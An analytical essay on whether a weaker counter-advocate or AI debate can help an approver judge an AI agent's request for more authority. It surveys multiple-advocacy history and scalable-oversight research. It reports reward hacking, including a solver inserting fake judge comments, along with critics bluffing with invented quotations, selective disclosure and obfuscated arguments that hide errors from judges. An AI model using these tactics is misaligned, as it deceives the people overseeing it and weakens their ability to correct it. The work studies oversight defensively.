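### Alexander George's condition of rough equality

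In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed that advocates from different parts of the government argue for different policies in front of the president. He thought a president should not rely on opposition arising by itself or on one person playing the part. The president, or an official acting as the system's custodian, has to make sure that every serious option has an advocate. The custodian must also equalise the advocates' resources or compensate for the differences, and watch for faults in the process. One of the nine faults George identified is that only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions. The finance director is in this position when nobody opposes the agent's request.

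George's main condition was that the advocates not differ greatly in influence, competence, information, analytical support or skill in bargaining and persuasion. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* defines influence broadly, counting access to the president, the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out the policy, and allies outside the executive branch. George also wanted the president to take part and to allow enough time for real argument. Pfiffner (2005) summarises the idea in *Presidential Decision Making*, saying that having staff who disagree doesn't guarantee that the president will hear the alternatives properly, so someone has to give their advocates similar resources.

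A rival AI that is weaker than the requester doesn't meet this condition on its own, but George also allowed for compensating the weaker side. The hospital group can give a weaker opponent the full order log, several weeks to study it and an analyst who reports to the finance director, but it can't easily provide equal skill in argument. George also valued generalists, who question specialists from outside their field and may ask about things the specialists take for granted. A less expert opponent can contribute in this way, provided that the expert has to answer and the approver can recognise a poor answer.

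The Vietnam War shows what can happen when one side of an argument has far less influence. George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, thought escalation would fail. In October 1964, he wrote a 67-page memorandum questioning the assumptions behind escalation and gave it to the secretaries of state and defence and to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. President Lyndon Johnson did not read it until late February 1965, after he had approved sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Ball kept arguing, including to Johnson directly, but Johnson sent more troops that summer.

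In a 1968 article in The Atlantic, James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the White House, described how the administration "domesticated" its doubters. Once Ball was known as the house devil's advocate, his colleagues could listen to him regularly, feel that they had heard the other side and continue as planned. Ball rejected the label because he meant what he said. His experience fits the laboratory finding that when people knew a devil's advocate had been assigned the role, it made no difference that they also knew the advocate was sincere.

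Ball at least remained part of the discussions. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey argued against the bombing in February 1965, and *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cites an account that the White House then excluded him from its main discussions for months. This gives dissenters some reason to accept the label of devil's advocate, which can protect them from being treated as disloyal, though it may also have made Ball easier to ignore.

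Bundy, the official who was supposed to keep the process fair, had taken a side as well. *The President's Man* (Destler, 2019) describes him as usually an honest broker between advisers, with Vietnam as the great exception. There he joined Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, in pressing a reluctant Johnson to escalate. In his 1972 article, George argued against combining these roles. He wanted the national security adviser to manage the debate without also advising the president on policy, defending existing policies in public or carrying out decisions. *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990) reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski later moved from broker to advocate in a similar way under President Carter. At the hospital, the equivalent mistake would be to let the manager who championed the purchasing agent decide which objections reach the finance director.

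It is hard to know how much this changed the outcome. Some accounts suggest Johnson had already let his advisers know he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. Pfiffner reports that Burke and others compared Johnson in 1965 with Dwight Eisenhower, who decided in 1954 not to send ground troops to Vietnam. Eisenhower wanted officials with different views to debate in front of him, while Johnson tended to discourage disagreement. Giving the advocates equal resources may achieve little if the approver doesn't want to hear the case against.

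George counted 1954 as an untidy success for multiple advocacy. He acknowledged that the officials argued vigorously without an adequate analysis of the situation. The army chief, Matthew Ridgway, was preparing a detailed study against intervention, but he seems to have submitted it after Eisenhower had decided. The knowledge that Ridgway opposed the plan and was working on the study may still have had some effect.

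### Destler's reply

In *Comment*, a reply to George in the American Political Science Review, Destler (1972) objected that George had carefully defined the custodian's job but paid very little attention to how its holder would get the leverage to do it. George had cited Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's adviser, as someone with a suitably limited role, but Destler answered that Cutler seemed to have had far less influence than the job would need. The objection applies to any counter-advocate whose authority is mostly formal. A policy may promise it the whole order log, but that helps little if the purchasing department can take two months to hand the log over.

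Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, an aide to President Kennedy, on why presidents don't weigh advice purely on its merits. A president choosing between two pieces of advice is also choosing between two advisers, and will listen more to the one who has to carry out the decision than to a bystander. The purchasing agent would carry out the decision and already does much of the daily work. Its opponent is deliberately kept a bystander, so it would be at a disadvantage even if the two were equally intelligent.

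In his *Rejoinder to "Comment" by I. M. Destler* (1972), George listed more occasions on which multiple advocacy seemed to have helped presidents avoid doubtful policies, including crises over Taiwan's offshore islands in 1954–55 and 1958 and over Laos in 1961. He also complained that Destler had not addressed the drawbacks of the alternative, a White House staff that controls the whole process. This complaint is fair, but the list doesn't resolve the question about leverage. George chose the cases himself, and he had admitted in the original article that his evidence on how the process fails came from a special class of decisions, mostly about whether to intervene or escalate.

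Thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which George wrote with Eric Stern, reviewed the research since then. It concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had improved some decisions and exposed avoidable errors, but that governments had applied the full system too unevenly for an easy evaluation. It found that devil's advocacy was some help against conformity, though seriously difficult to make work. The verdict is moderately favourable, but George had developed the theory himself, and the advocates were mostly senior officials backed by their departments.

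## Does hearing a second AI help a judge who knows less than both?

Human judges tend to decide more accurately after hearing two AIs argue opposite sides, although the gains are moderate and the samples are small. Results for AI judges are mixed, and a second AI makes some of them less accurate. These experiments resemble a request for AI authority more closely than planning meetings or canonisations do, because the speakers are AI systems that know more than the judge. But no AI in them asks for more authority. The judges decide questions such as whether the United States once banned supersonic passenger flights, or whether a piece of code works.

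### Why refuting a lie might be easier than telling one

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. A liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while the opponent only has to show the judge one flaw in it, so the judge can settle that small point instead of the whole question.

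If the purchasing agent falsely claimed that every supplier it recommended had delivered on time, the finance director could disprove it by reading only two delivery notes, once someone pointed them out. Theorists have since proved versions of the premise under strict assumptions, but whether it holds for real judges and models is an empirical question.

The premise is about lies, but the agent's request was true, though selective. With the order log, showing what the request left out may be as easy as exposing a lie, because the figure "three in eight" takes a minute to explain and a few more to confirm.

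The first experiments gave mixed results that depended largely on whether the debaters could see something the judge could not. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge. They found that debate between AIs helped, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

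The hospital's order log falls between a hidden text and a visible one. The finance director can open it but has no time to read it, so a debater who quotes the relevant lines still helps.

### People judging AI debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 native English speakers recruited online. The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general claims, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. In this example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it paid for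 research into them and concluded that they were not viable.

Next, the participant read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and neither had information about what the participant believed. In the consultancy version, the participant questioned a single copy, which had instructions to defend the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Everyone then chose again. Each person judged only one question.

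| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 41.3 percent | 51.25 percent |
| Correct after | 57.6 percent | 48.75 percent |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58 before, 68 after | 57 before, 73 after |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small decline with consultancy is not. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. After a consultancy, people gave up right answers (18 of 41) about as often as wrong ones (16 of 39). The consultant seems to have been persuasive whether or not it was defending the right answer.

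Consultancy also raised judges' confidence more than debate did, without making them more accurate on average. A finance director who had questioned only the purchasing agent could come away much surer of the decision but no more likely to be right. Confidence was a better sign of accuracy after a debate. Carro and colleagues pooled several of their debate groups and found that 61 percent of all final answers were correct, compared with 74 percent of answers given with a confidence of at least 75.

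The evidence for a difference between the two procedures is weaker than the evidence that the debate group improved. That group started unusually low for questions with two possible answers, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. After debate, more than four in ten people had the wrong answer. Participants who began with the false general belief improved from 20 to 44 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

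Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit spreads to related questions. After a debate about the supersonic ban, 89 people answered a different question about supersonic aircraft. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent before the debate, and the result was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because 58.4 percent is close to the 57.6 percent in the main experiment. But with so few participants, the true difference between those two scores could be 13 or even 15 points. A good debate about the agent's spending limit therefore may not prepare a director to judge its choice of suppliers.

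Combining judges' votes produced the highest accuracy. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority voting raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1 to 62.5 percent, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The members of these groups never met, so these results are calculations of what voting would have achieved. Other participants did meet, in online rooms of two to four judges, but their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0 percent before discussion to 62.2 percent after.

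Discussion had helped the groups choosing an airline pilot, but each member of those groups knew different facts. Here, everyone in a group had read the same debate and had little new to tell the others. If the hospital group wanted three people to decide on the agent's request after the same hearing, separate votes might work better than a meeting.

People with strong opinions are a harder test. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, used 121 claims about COVID-19 and human judges with differing beliefs about it. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy there too, but these judges started out more accurate and gained less from debate than the people in Carro and colleagues' own experiment. A director who championed the purchasing agent last year is probably more like those judges than like people who had never thought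 about supersonic aircraft.

### AI judges and the advantage a critic needs

An organisation with thousands of agents may want an AI to decide routine requests, or at least screen them. Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI judges and got mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of these facts were probably in the larger models' training data, so the false side could lower their accuracy more than the true side could raise it.

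They also instructed some AI judges to hold the false general belief. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. This looks like the bolstering that Nemeth found in people who faced a devil's advocate, but the model may simply have been following its instructions.

Adding more AI judges did little to fix this. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent. Copies in the minority were much more likely than the rest to change their answer, whether or not they had been right. Panels of seven judges from a mix of models, however, improved with discussion, from 58 to 64 percent.

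*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates what distinguishes AI judges that benefit from hearing a second AI from those that don't. A strong model, the *proposer*, writes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle made of coloured grids. A second copy of that model, the *critic*, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden evidence to reveal. In the comparison procedure, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

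The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge and did not help.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues read samples of the judges' reasoning and counted how often a correct verdict involved some independent checking. The judges that benefited checked in at least nine cases out of ten when a critic was present. One that didn't benefit, a small OpenAI model, checked in 67 to 82 percent of cases when it heard only the proposer, but in 16 to 31 percent when there was also a critic, because it tended to summarise the disagreement instead. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a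 rule.

In an update that June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. The table gives *macro-F1* scores for all eight combinations of models and tasks. For correct solutions, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right and R is the share of correct solutions that it recognises. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. A perfect judge scores 1.

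| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | With the proposer's defence | With defence and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
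| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

The mathematics rows come close to measuring the harm from one-sided persuasion and how well a critic remedies it. All three judges did worse after the proposer defended its solution than when they saw only the solution. Adding the critic raised one judge above its starting point, returned gpt-oss-20B almost exactly to its starting point, and recovered less than half of the loss for the third. An approver in gpt-oss-20B's position would therefore do as well without hearing the speeches. In logic and code, the proposer's defence did little harm, and the critic either clearly helped or made no difference.

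A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument, the judges that had benefited reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. This is encouraging for a slow or inexpert opponent, who might manage one careful written objection but lose a long exchange.

However, the judges may have gained more from the critic's verdict than from its reasons. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and only 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to err on the hardest problems, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably "rubber stamping". A commenter on their post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that this was not adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer, and that it was more like an assisted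 grader. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial.

A critic that may agree or disagree gives the judge useful information just by choosing a side. A counter-advocate objects to every request, so the side it takes gives the judge no such information. The gains in the table are therefore probably larger than a hospital could expect from a counter-advocate.

The hospital group would normally test whether the counter-advocate is as capable as the purchasing agent. Elasky and colleagues' finding about the critic's advantage still suggests a second test, which is whether the counter-advocate is better than the finance director at spotting a bad request. An opponent weaker than the agent could pass that test. Nobody knows how well such an opponent would do, because the critic in these experiments was always a copy of the proposer.

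### A critic that gains only from refusal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied a critic whose incentives are much closer to a counter-advocate's. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs similar to those it was rewarded for. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model without the answer key voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The solver's reward, *r*, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a copy of the solver criticised the solution before the vote and received 1 − *r*, so it was rewarded only for votes against the solution.

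Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*. Its approval ratings kept rising while its answers got worse. It began inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

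With a critic, the solver still skipped steps but did not pick up these habits, and the judge's ability to recognise correct answers held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the rewards came from the answer key. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because someone without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

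The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit each criticism to between 50 and 150 words, and they think this training is likely to produce a critic that fools the judge unless something restrains it. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers also told some critics to confirm correct solutions. By late in training those critics rarely conceded, just like critics told to attack, because the reward outweighed the instruction.

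Further tests deliberately weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but their critic had no reason to bluff. Letting a requester reply probably helps more when the opponent is rewarded for winning, and when the approver is less able to catch an invented quotation.

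In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues also used critics that did not learn during training, and these worked no better than having no critic. A similar problem could arise at the hospital if the agent learned from each decision which arguments the director accepts, while its opponent stayed the same. An agent that makes two requests a year would get far less practice than a model in training, so any such effect would develop more slowly.

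### When a few fact checks make a judge worse

A small, informal test from April 2026 suggests that an approver who trusts neither side may do worse by independently checking a few claims than by checking none. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, debated questions about invented countries, and one of them always argued for the wrong answer. The debaters could read descriptions of these countries, but the judge, either another copy of the same model or a much smaller Llama model, could not. The judge could submit a fixed number of assertions to a checker, which had the descriptions and reported whether they supported, contradicted or did not address each assertion.

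| Checks allowed | Wrong side won, large judge | Wrong side won, small judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 percent | 18.6 percent |
| One | 8.8 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Two | 9.4 percent | 26.1 percent |
| Five | 5.3 percent | 23.0 percent |
| Twenty | 0 percent | Not tested |

Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for twenty checks, which covers only 39. One of the two main causes of the new errors was mostly a fault in the checker, which sometimes gave a misleading "no" when the judge checked an essentially correct statement from the honest side. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine without dispute. The text recorded the payment and did not mention any dispute, but the checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed", which made the honest side look unreliable.

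In other debates, the judge verified a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side and took this as a reason to believe the whole case. About 80 percent of the small judge's new errors were of this kind. A finance director at the hospital could easily make the same mistake by checking the agent's 96 percent acceptance rate, finding it accurate, and then trusting the request as a whole.

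Twenty checks produced no errors, so checking itself is not the problem. A judge with only one or two checks has to know which claims the decision depends on, and a less informed judge is bad at identifying them. A counter-advocate could help by telling the director to check the largest orders first, although the agent would presumably have its own suggestions.

### How far behind the debaters can a judge be?

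Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well debate works as the judge falls further behind the debaters. They measured the distance with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that turns the results of many games into one number per player. The difference between two ratings gives each player's expected share of wins. For a player with rating A against one with rating B, that share is

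1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Equal players each expect to win half their games. A player 100 points behind expects to win 36 percent, and one 400 points behind expects to win 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. They then used the results of simulated debates to rate separately how well each model judged and how well it debated. Models with higher general ratings were better judges, but in most of the tests they were not noticeably better at persuading a judge. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that making the approver more capable improves its decisions more than making the debaters more capable worsens them.

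They estimate that with a general gap of 400 points, the judge would reach the right verdict 51.7 percent of the time. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate would add almost nothing at that gap, even though 51.7 percent is far above the 9 percent a chess player would expect to score against an opponent rated 400 points higher. The figure is also an extrapolation, since the models in the study spanned fewer than 300 points on Chatbot Arena. All of them date from April 2025 or earlier.

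The 51.7 percent estimate is for a judge weaker than both debaters, so it does not give the chance that a weak counter-advocate defeats a strong requester.

### Equal debaters and questions with answers

In most of these experiments, the judge knew less than both debaters, but the debaters were equally capable. Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model, as did the April test, and the critics in Elasky's and Kenton's experiments were copies of the model they criticised. A hospital's rival AI may well be weaker than the purchasing agent, and experiments with equal debaters cannot show how much of the benefit remains when one side argues better.

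The questions also had known answers, because researchers need an answer key to score the judges. Some of the dispute over the purchasing agent can be checked in the same way, such as whether managers changed five of the eight largest drafts. But the director mainly has to predict how the agent will handle $500,000 orders next year, which nobody can look up, and decide how much risk of a late delivery to accept to spare managers some paperwork, which depends on what the hospitals value. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely plausible or flattering. Carro and colleagues left out matters of opinion because a change in someone's view would not have shown that their judgment had improved.

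Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break a vague question into smaller claims that a judge can check, though they have not tested this. At the hospital, a counter-advocate could replace "Is the agent ready to choose suppliers?" with "Why did two of the six new suppliers deliver late?" The purchasing staff could find that out in an afternoon. The director would still have to decide how many late deliveries the hospitals can tolerate, and two capable debaters could each make a good case for a different number.

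## When could the weaker side win in theory?

In theory, a weaker opponent can win when the dispute depends on facts that it can find and the approver can check. Its chances are worse when the two sides disagree about what a fact means, or when the requester's argument is so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. Economists have studied interested parties who choose which true facts to show a decision-maker, and computer scientists have studied debates between AI systems of very different power. Their theorems describe idealised parties, and none concerns a request for authority.

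### Reading silence as bad news

Suppose the purchasing agent can withhold facts from the order log but cannot forge them. Economists call such facts *verifiable*. According to conventional wisdom, rival parties who can disclose verifiable facts will together reveal everything relevant. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this belief and found that a decision-maker's suspicion is sometimes enough to bring out the facts without any rivalry.

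The finance director knows that the log contains eight drafts for more than $100,000, and asks the agent how many of them managers accepted unchanged. The agent can answer and prove it from the log, or say nothing. If the director considers every number from zero to eight equally likely, she will credit a silent agent with the average, four. An agent with five or more would therefore rather answer. The director knows this, so she takes silence to mean four or fewer, with an average of two, and an agent with three or four would then rather answer. She now takes silence to mean two or fewer. The reasoning continues until she takes silence to mean zero, so the agent, whose true figure is three, has to disclose it or have her assume it is zero.

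This requires a lot of the director. Milgrom and Roberts assume a decision-maker who thinks strategically, knows which variables matter and knows what the interested party wants. The director knows what the agent wants. But the 96 percent acceptance rate in the agent's original request was misleading because the director had not thought of sorting the drafts by size, and so had no reason to be suspicious when the request left out that breakdown.

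Silence must also have no innocent explanation. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, while one with a bad result keeps quiet and looks the same as one whose test was inconclusive, so some information always stays hidden. Suppose a new supplier is as likely to be reliable as not, and the agent's check gives a clear answer four times in five. If the agent says nothing, the chance that the supplier is reliable is 17 percent. If the check gives a clear answer only one time in five, that chance is 44 percent, so the director learns very little from silence. An agent can hide more when it can plausibly claim not to know.

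The director at least knows that the agent wants approval. *Strategic Argumentation* considers a financial adviser who cannot lie, but who may be honest or may earn a commission on one of the funds. A client who doesn't know which will struggle to interpret what the adviser leaves out.

### What an opponent adds

A counter-advocate can make up for much of what the director lacks. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition reduces or even removes the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic thinking. The agent wants to hide any fact that makes approval less likely, and the counter-advocate wants to show it. The director doesn't have to know that order size matters, because the counter-advocate will bring up the "three in eight" figure unprompted.

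This argument is the most encouraging result for a weak opponent because it doesn't depend on eloquence. A purchasing manager who finds the right page of the log and hands it over achieves as much as a brilliant advocate would. But the manager has to know about the page, and an agent that has processed every order will know the log better.

The opponent also needs a reason to oppose the request. If the hospital group asked for comments from a warehouse AI that would gain from larger orders, neither system would have a reason to mention late deliveries. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition does not generally protect an unsophisticated or badly informed decision-maker, and that in some settings it works only if the decision-maker is also sceptical.

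The cases so far assume that the facts are already in a log, but often somebody has to produce them, for example by running a trial. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) studies persuaders who start out knowing no more than the decision-maker and choose what information to generate. Adding a persuader can leave the decision-maker knowing more or less. Competitors are guaranteed to reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants, if and only if a certain condition holds. Roughly, each persuader must be able to bring about any more informative outcome on its own, regardless of what the others have chosen. The companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), lets every sender choose any test, including one whose results depend on the other senders' tests, and finds that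 greater competition tends to produce more information.

A purchasing manager who can only read the log doesn't meet this condition. The agent could run a pilot of switching suppliers for a month, but the manager couldn't, so the agent would decide whether and how to run it to suit itself. A red team with a working copy of the purchasing system comes much closer.

### Winning on discovery and losing on interpretation

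The disclosure argument depends on the approver understanding a fact once it is disclosed. But a requester that cannot hide a fact can still dispute what the fact means.

An expansion is safe here if the agent could use its wider powers for a year without causing a serious shortage or loss. Suppose the director thinks the requested expansion has an 80 percent chance of being safe, or odds of 4 to 1, and will approve it if the chance reaches 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the expansion is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the expansion is unsafe. Under Bayes' rule, the director multiplies the odds by the ratio for each new piece of evidence.

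The agent presents four favourable results, each with a ratio of 1.5, meaning that it is 1.5 times as likely if the expansion is safe as if it is unsafe. The counter-advocate then reveals that managers changed five of the eight largest drafts, which has a ratio of 1/8.

| Evidence so far | Odds that it is safe | Chance that it is safe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80 percent | Refuse |
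| Four favourable results | 20.25 to 1 | 95 percent | Approve |
| The same, with the adverse fact read as 1/8 | 2.5 to 1 | 72 percent | Refuse |
| The same, with the adverse fact read as 1/2 | 10.1 to 1 | 91 percent | Approve |

The counter-advocate wins by finding one fact that outweighs all four favourable results, without rebutting any of them. But the request succeeds if the agent replies that most of the changes were trivial and persuades the director that the fact is only twice as likely if the expansion is unsafe as if it is safe. The agent doesn't have to explain the fact away completely, because any likelihood ratio (safe to unsafe) above 4/9 is enough.

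The arithmetic is the same under either reading, but whether the agent has misled the director depends on which one is right. If two of the five changes were only new delivery addresses, 1/8 may have been an exaggeration and the reply a fair correction.

A counter-advocate can also question the multiplication, which is valid only if the four results are independent once we know whether the expansion is safe. If all four came from the same 240 drafts, they might count as no more than two independent results. That would put the director's odds at exactly 9 to 1, the threshold.

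The director in this example makes a larger mistake by ignoring how the agent selected its evidence. Suppose the agent could choose four of twenty results to present, and each result had a 60 percent chance of being favourable if the expansion was safe and a 40 percent chance if it was unsafe, which gives the ratio of 1.5. The agent would almost certainly have four favourable results if the expansion was safe, but it would also have them 98 percent of the time if it was unsafe. A director who knew only that the agent had found four should therefore stay about 80 percent confident that the expansion was safe, instead of rising to 95 percent, and would refuse the request without hearing an opponent. The director should also discount the adverse fact, because someone who searches 240 drafts for trouble will usually find some.

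### Checking a long argument at one step

One way to settle a dispute between 1/8 and 1/2 is to break it into smaller questions until the director can answer one directly. The theory of debate builds on this idea. The original theorem of Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power, so the theorem was little use to a weaker side. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest side can win with far less computation than its opponent uses.

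In one version, debater A writes out a complete argument step by step, debater B names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be false, and an opponent able to work through the whole argument can find it. If every step is correct, B has no false step to find. The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and it can win even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

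In another version, A doesn't have to show every step. It states what the situation should be halfway through the argument, and B picks the half that contains the mistake. They then divide that half in the same way, so an argument of 1,024 steps is narrowed to one step after ten choices.

People often disagree about a single step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the method to uncertain judgements. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. B disputes the estimate, and a panel of people votes. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. With uncertain judgements, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60 percent of the time and a false one at most 40 percent, and repeating the debate widens the difference. The method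 takes more work if slight shifts in people's answers could change the conclusion.

This is the strongest theoretical support for an opponent with much less computing power than the requester. The opponent still needs enough power to work through the honest argument. A rival AI might be able to follow a supply forecast with 50,000 steps, but a purchasing manager could not. The theorem also requires that a person could in principle check the whole argument, and that the debaters can predict very accurately what people would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities, and that people's judgements can be wrong.

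### Mistakes that nobody can find

Writing out and checking a whole argument is a lot of work, so it would be convenient if debaters could outline it and expand only the part in dispute. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a serious problem with this. Barnes and Christiano had run debates between people, many about physics questions, and had blocked several ways of cheating. For example, a debater could mislead the judge using only true statements, so the rules were changed to let the opponent challenge whether the statements really supported the answer. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution to it.

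Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick mathematical test proves that it has smaller factors without revealing them, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. To argue that it has no smaller factors, a dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor. Splitting the range again only produces more claims of the same kind.

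Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, because the proof from the quick test is visibly easier to follow. They had more trouble with ordinary arguments. A dishonest debater can support an answer with a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim with another chosen in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater probably has several reasonable-sounding false claims to use in defending the false answer.

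An honest argument can look much like an obfuscated one, because it may also be long and depend on every step being right. Two honest physics arguments each had about thirty steps with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a step for the honest side to win. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument will be correct, but so will nearly every step in an obfuscated one. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks twenty at random, the chance of finding the error is 2 percent.

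The purchasing agent could honestly present the hospital with such an argument. Suppose it submits 1,000 linked forecasts implying that letting it choose suppliers freely will save $2 million without increasing the risk of shortages. The counter-advocate remembers that two of the six new suppliers delivered late and thinks the plan must be too optimistic, but can only say that each forecast has a small chance of being wrong. A more capable counter-advocate might have the same trouble, since even the agent may not know where the mistake is.

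Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument in their favour.

### Making the requester find the error

Doubly-efficient debate avoids hidden mistakes because everything is written out. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shorter form of argument and instead changes who has to find the error.

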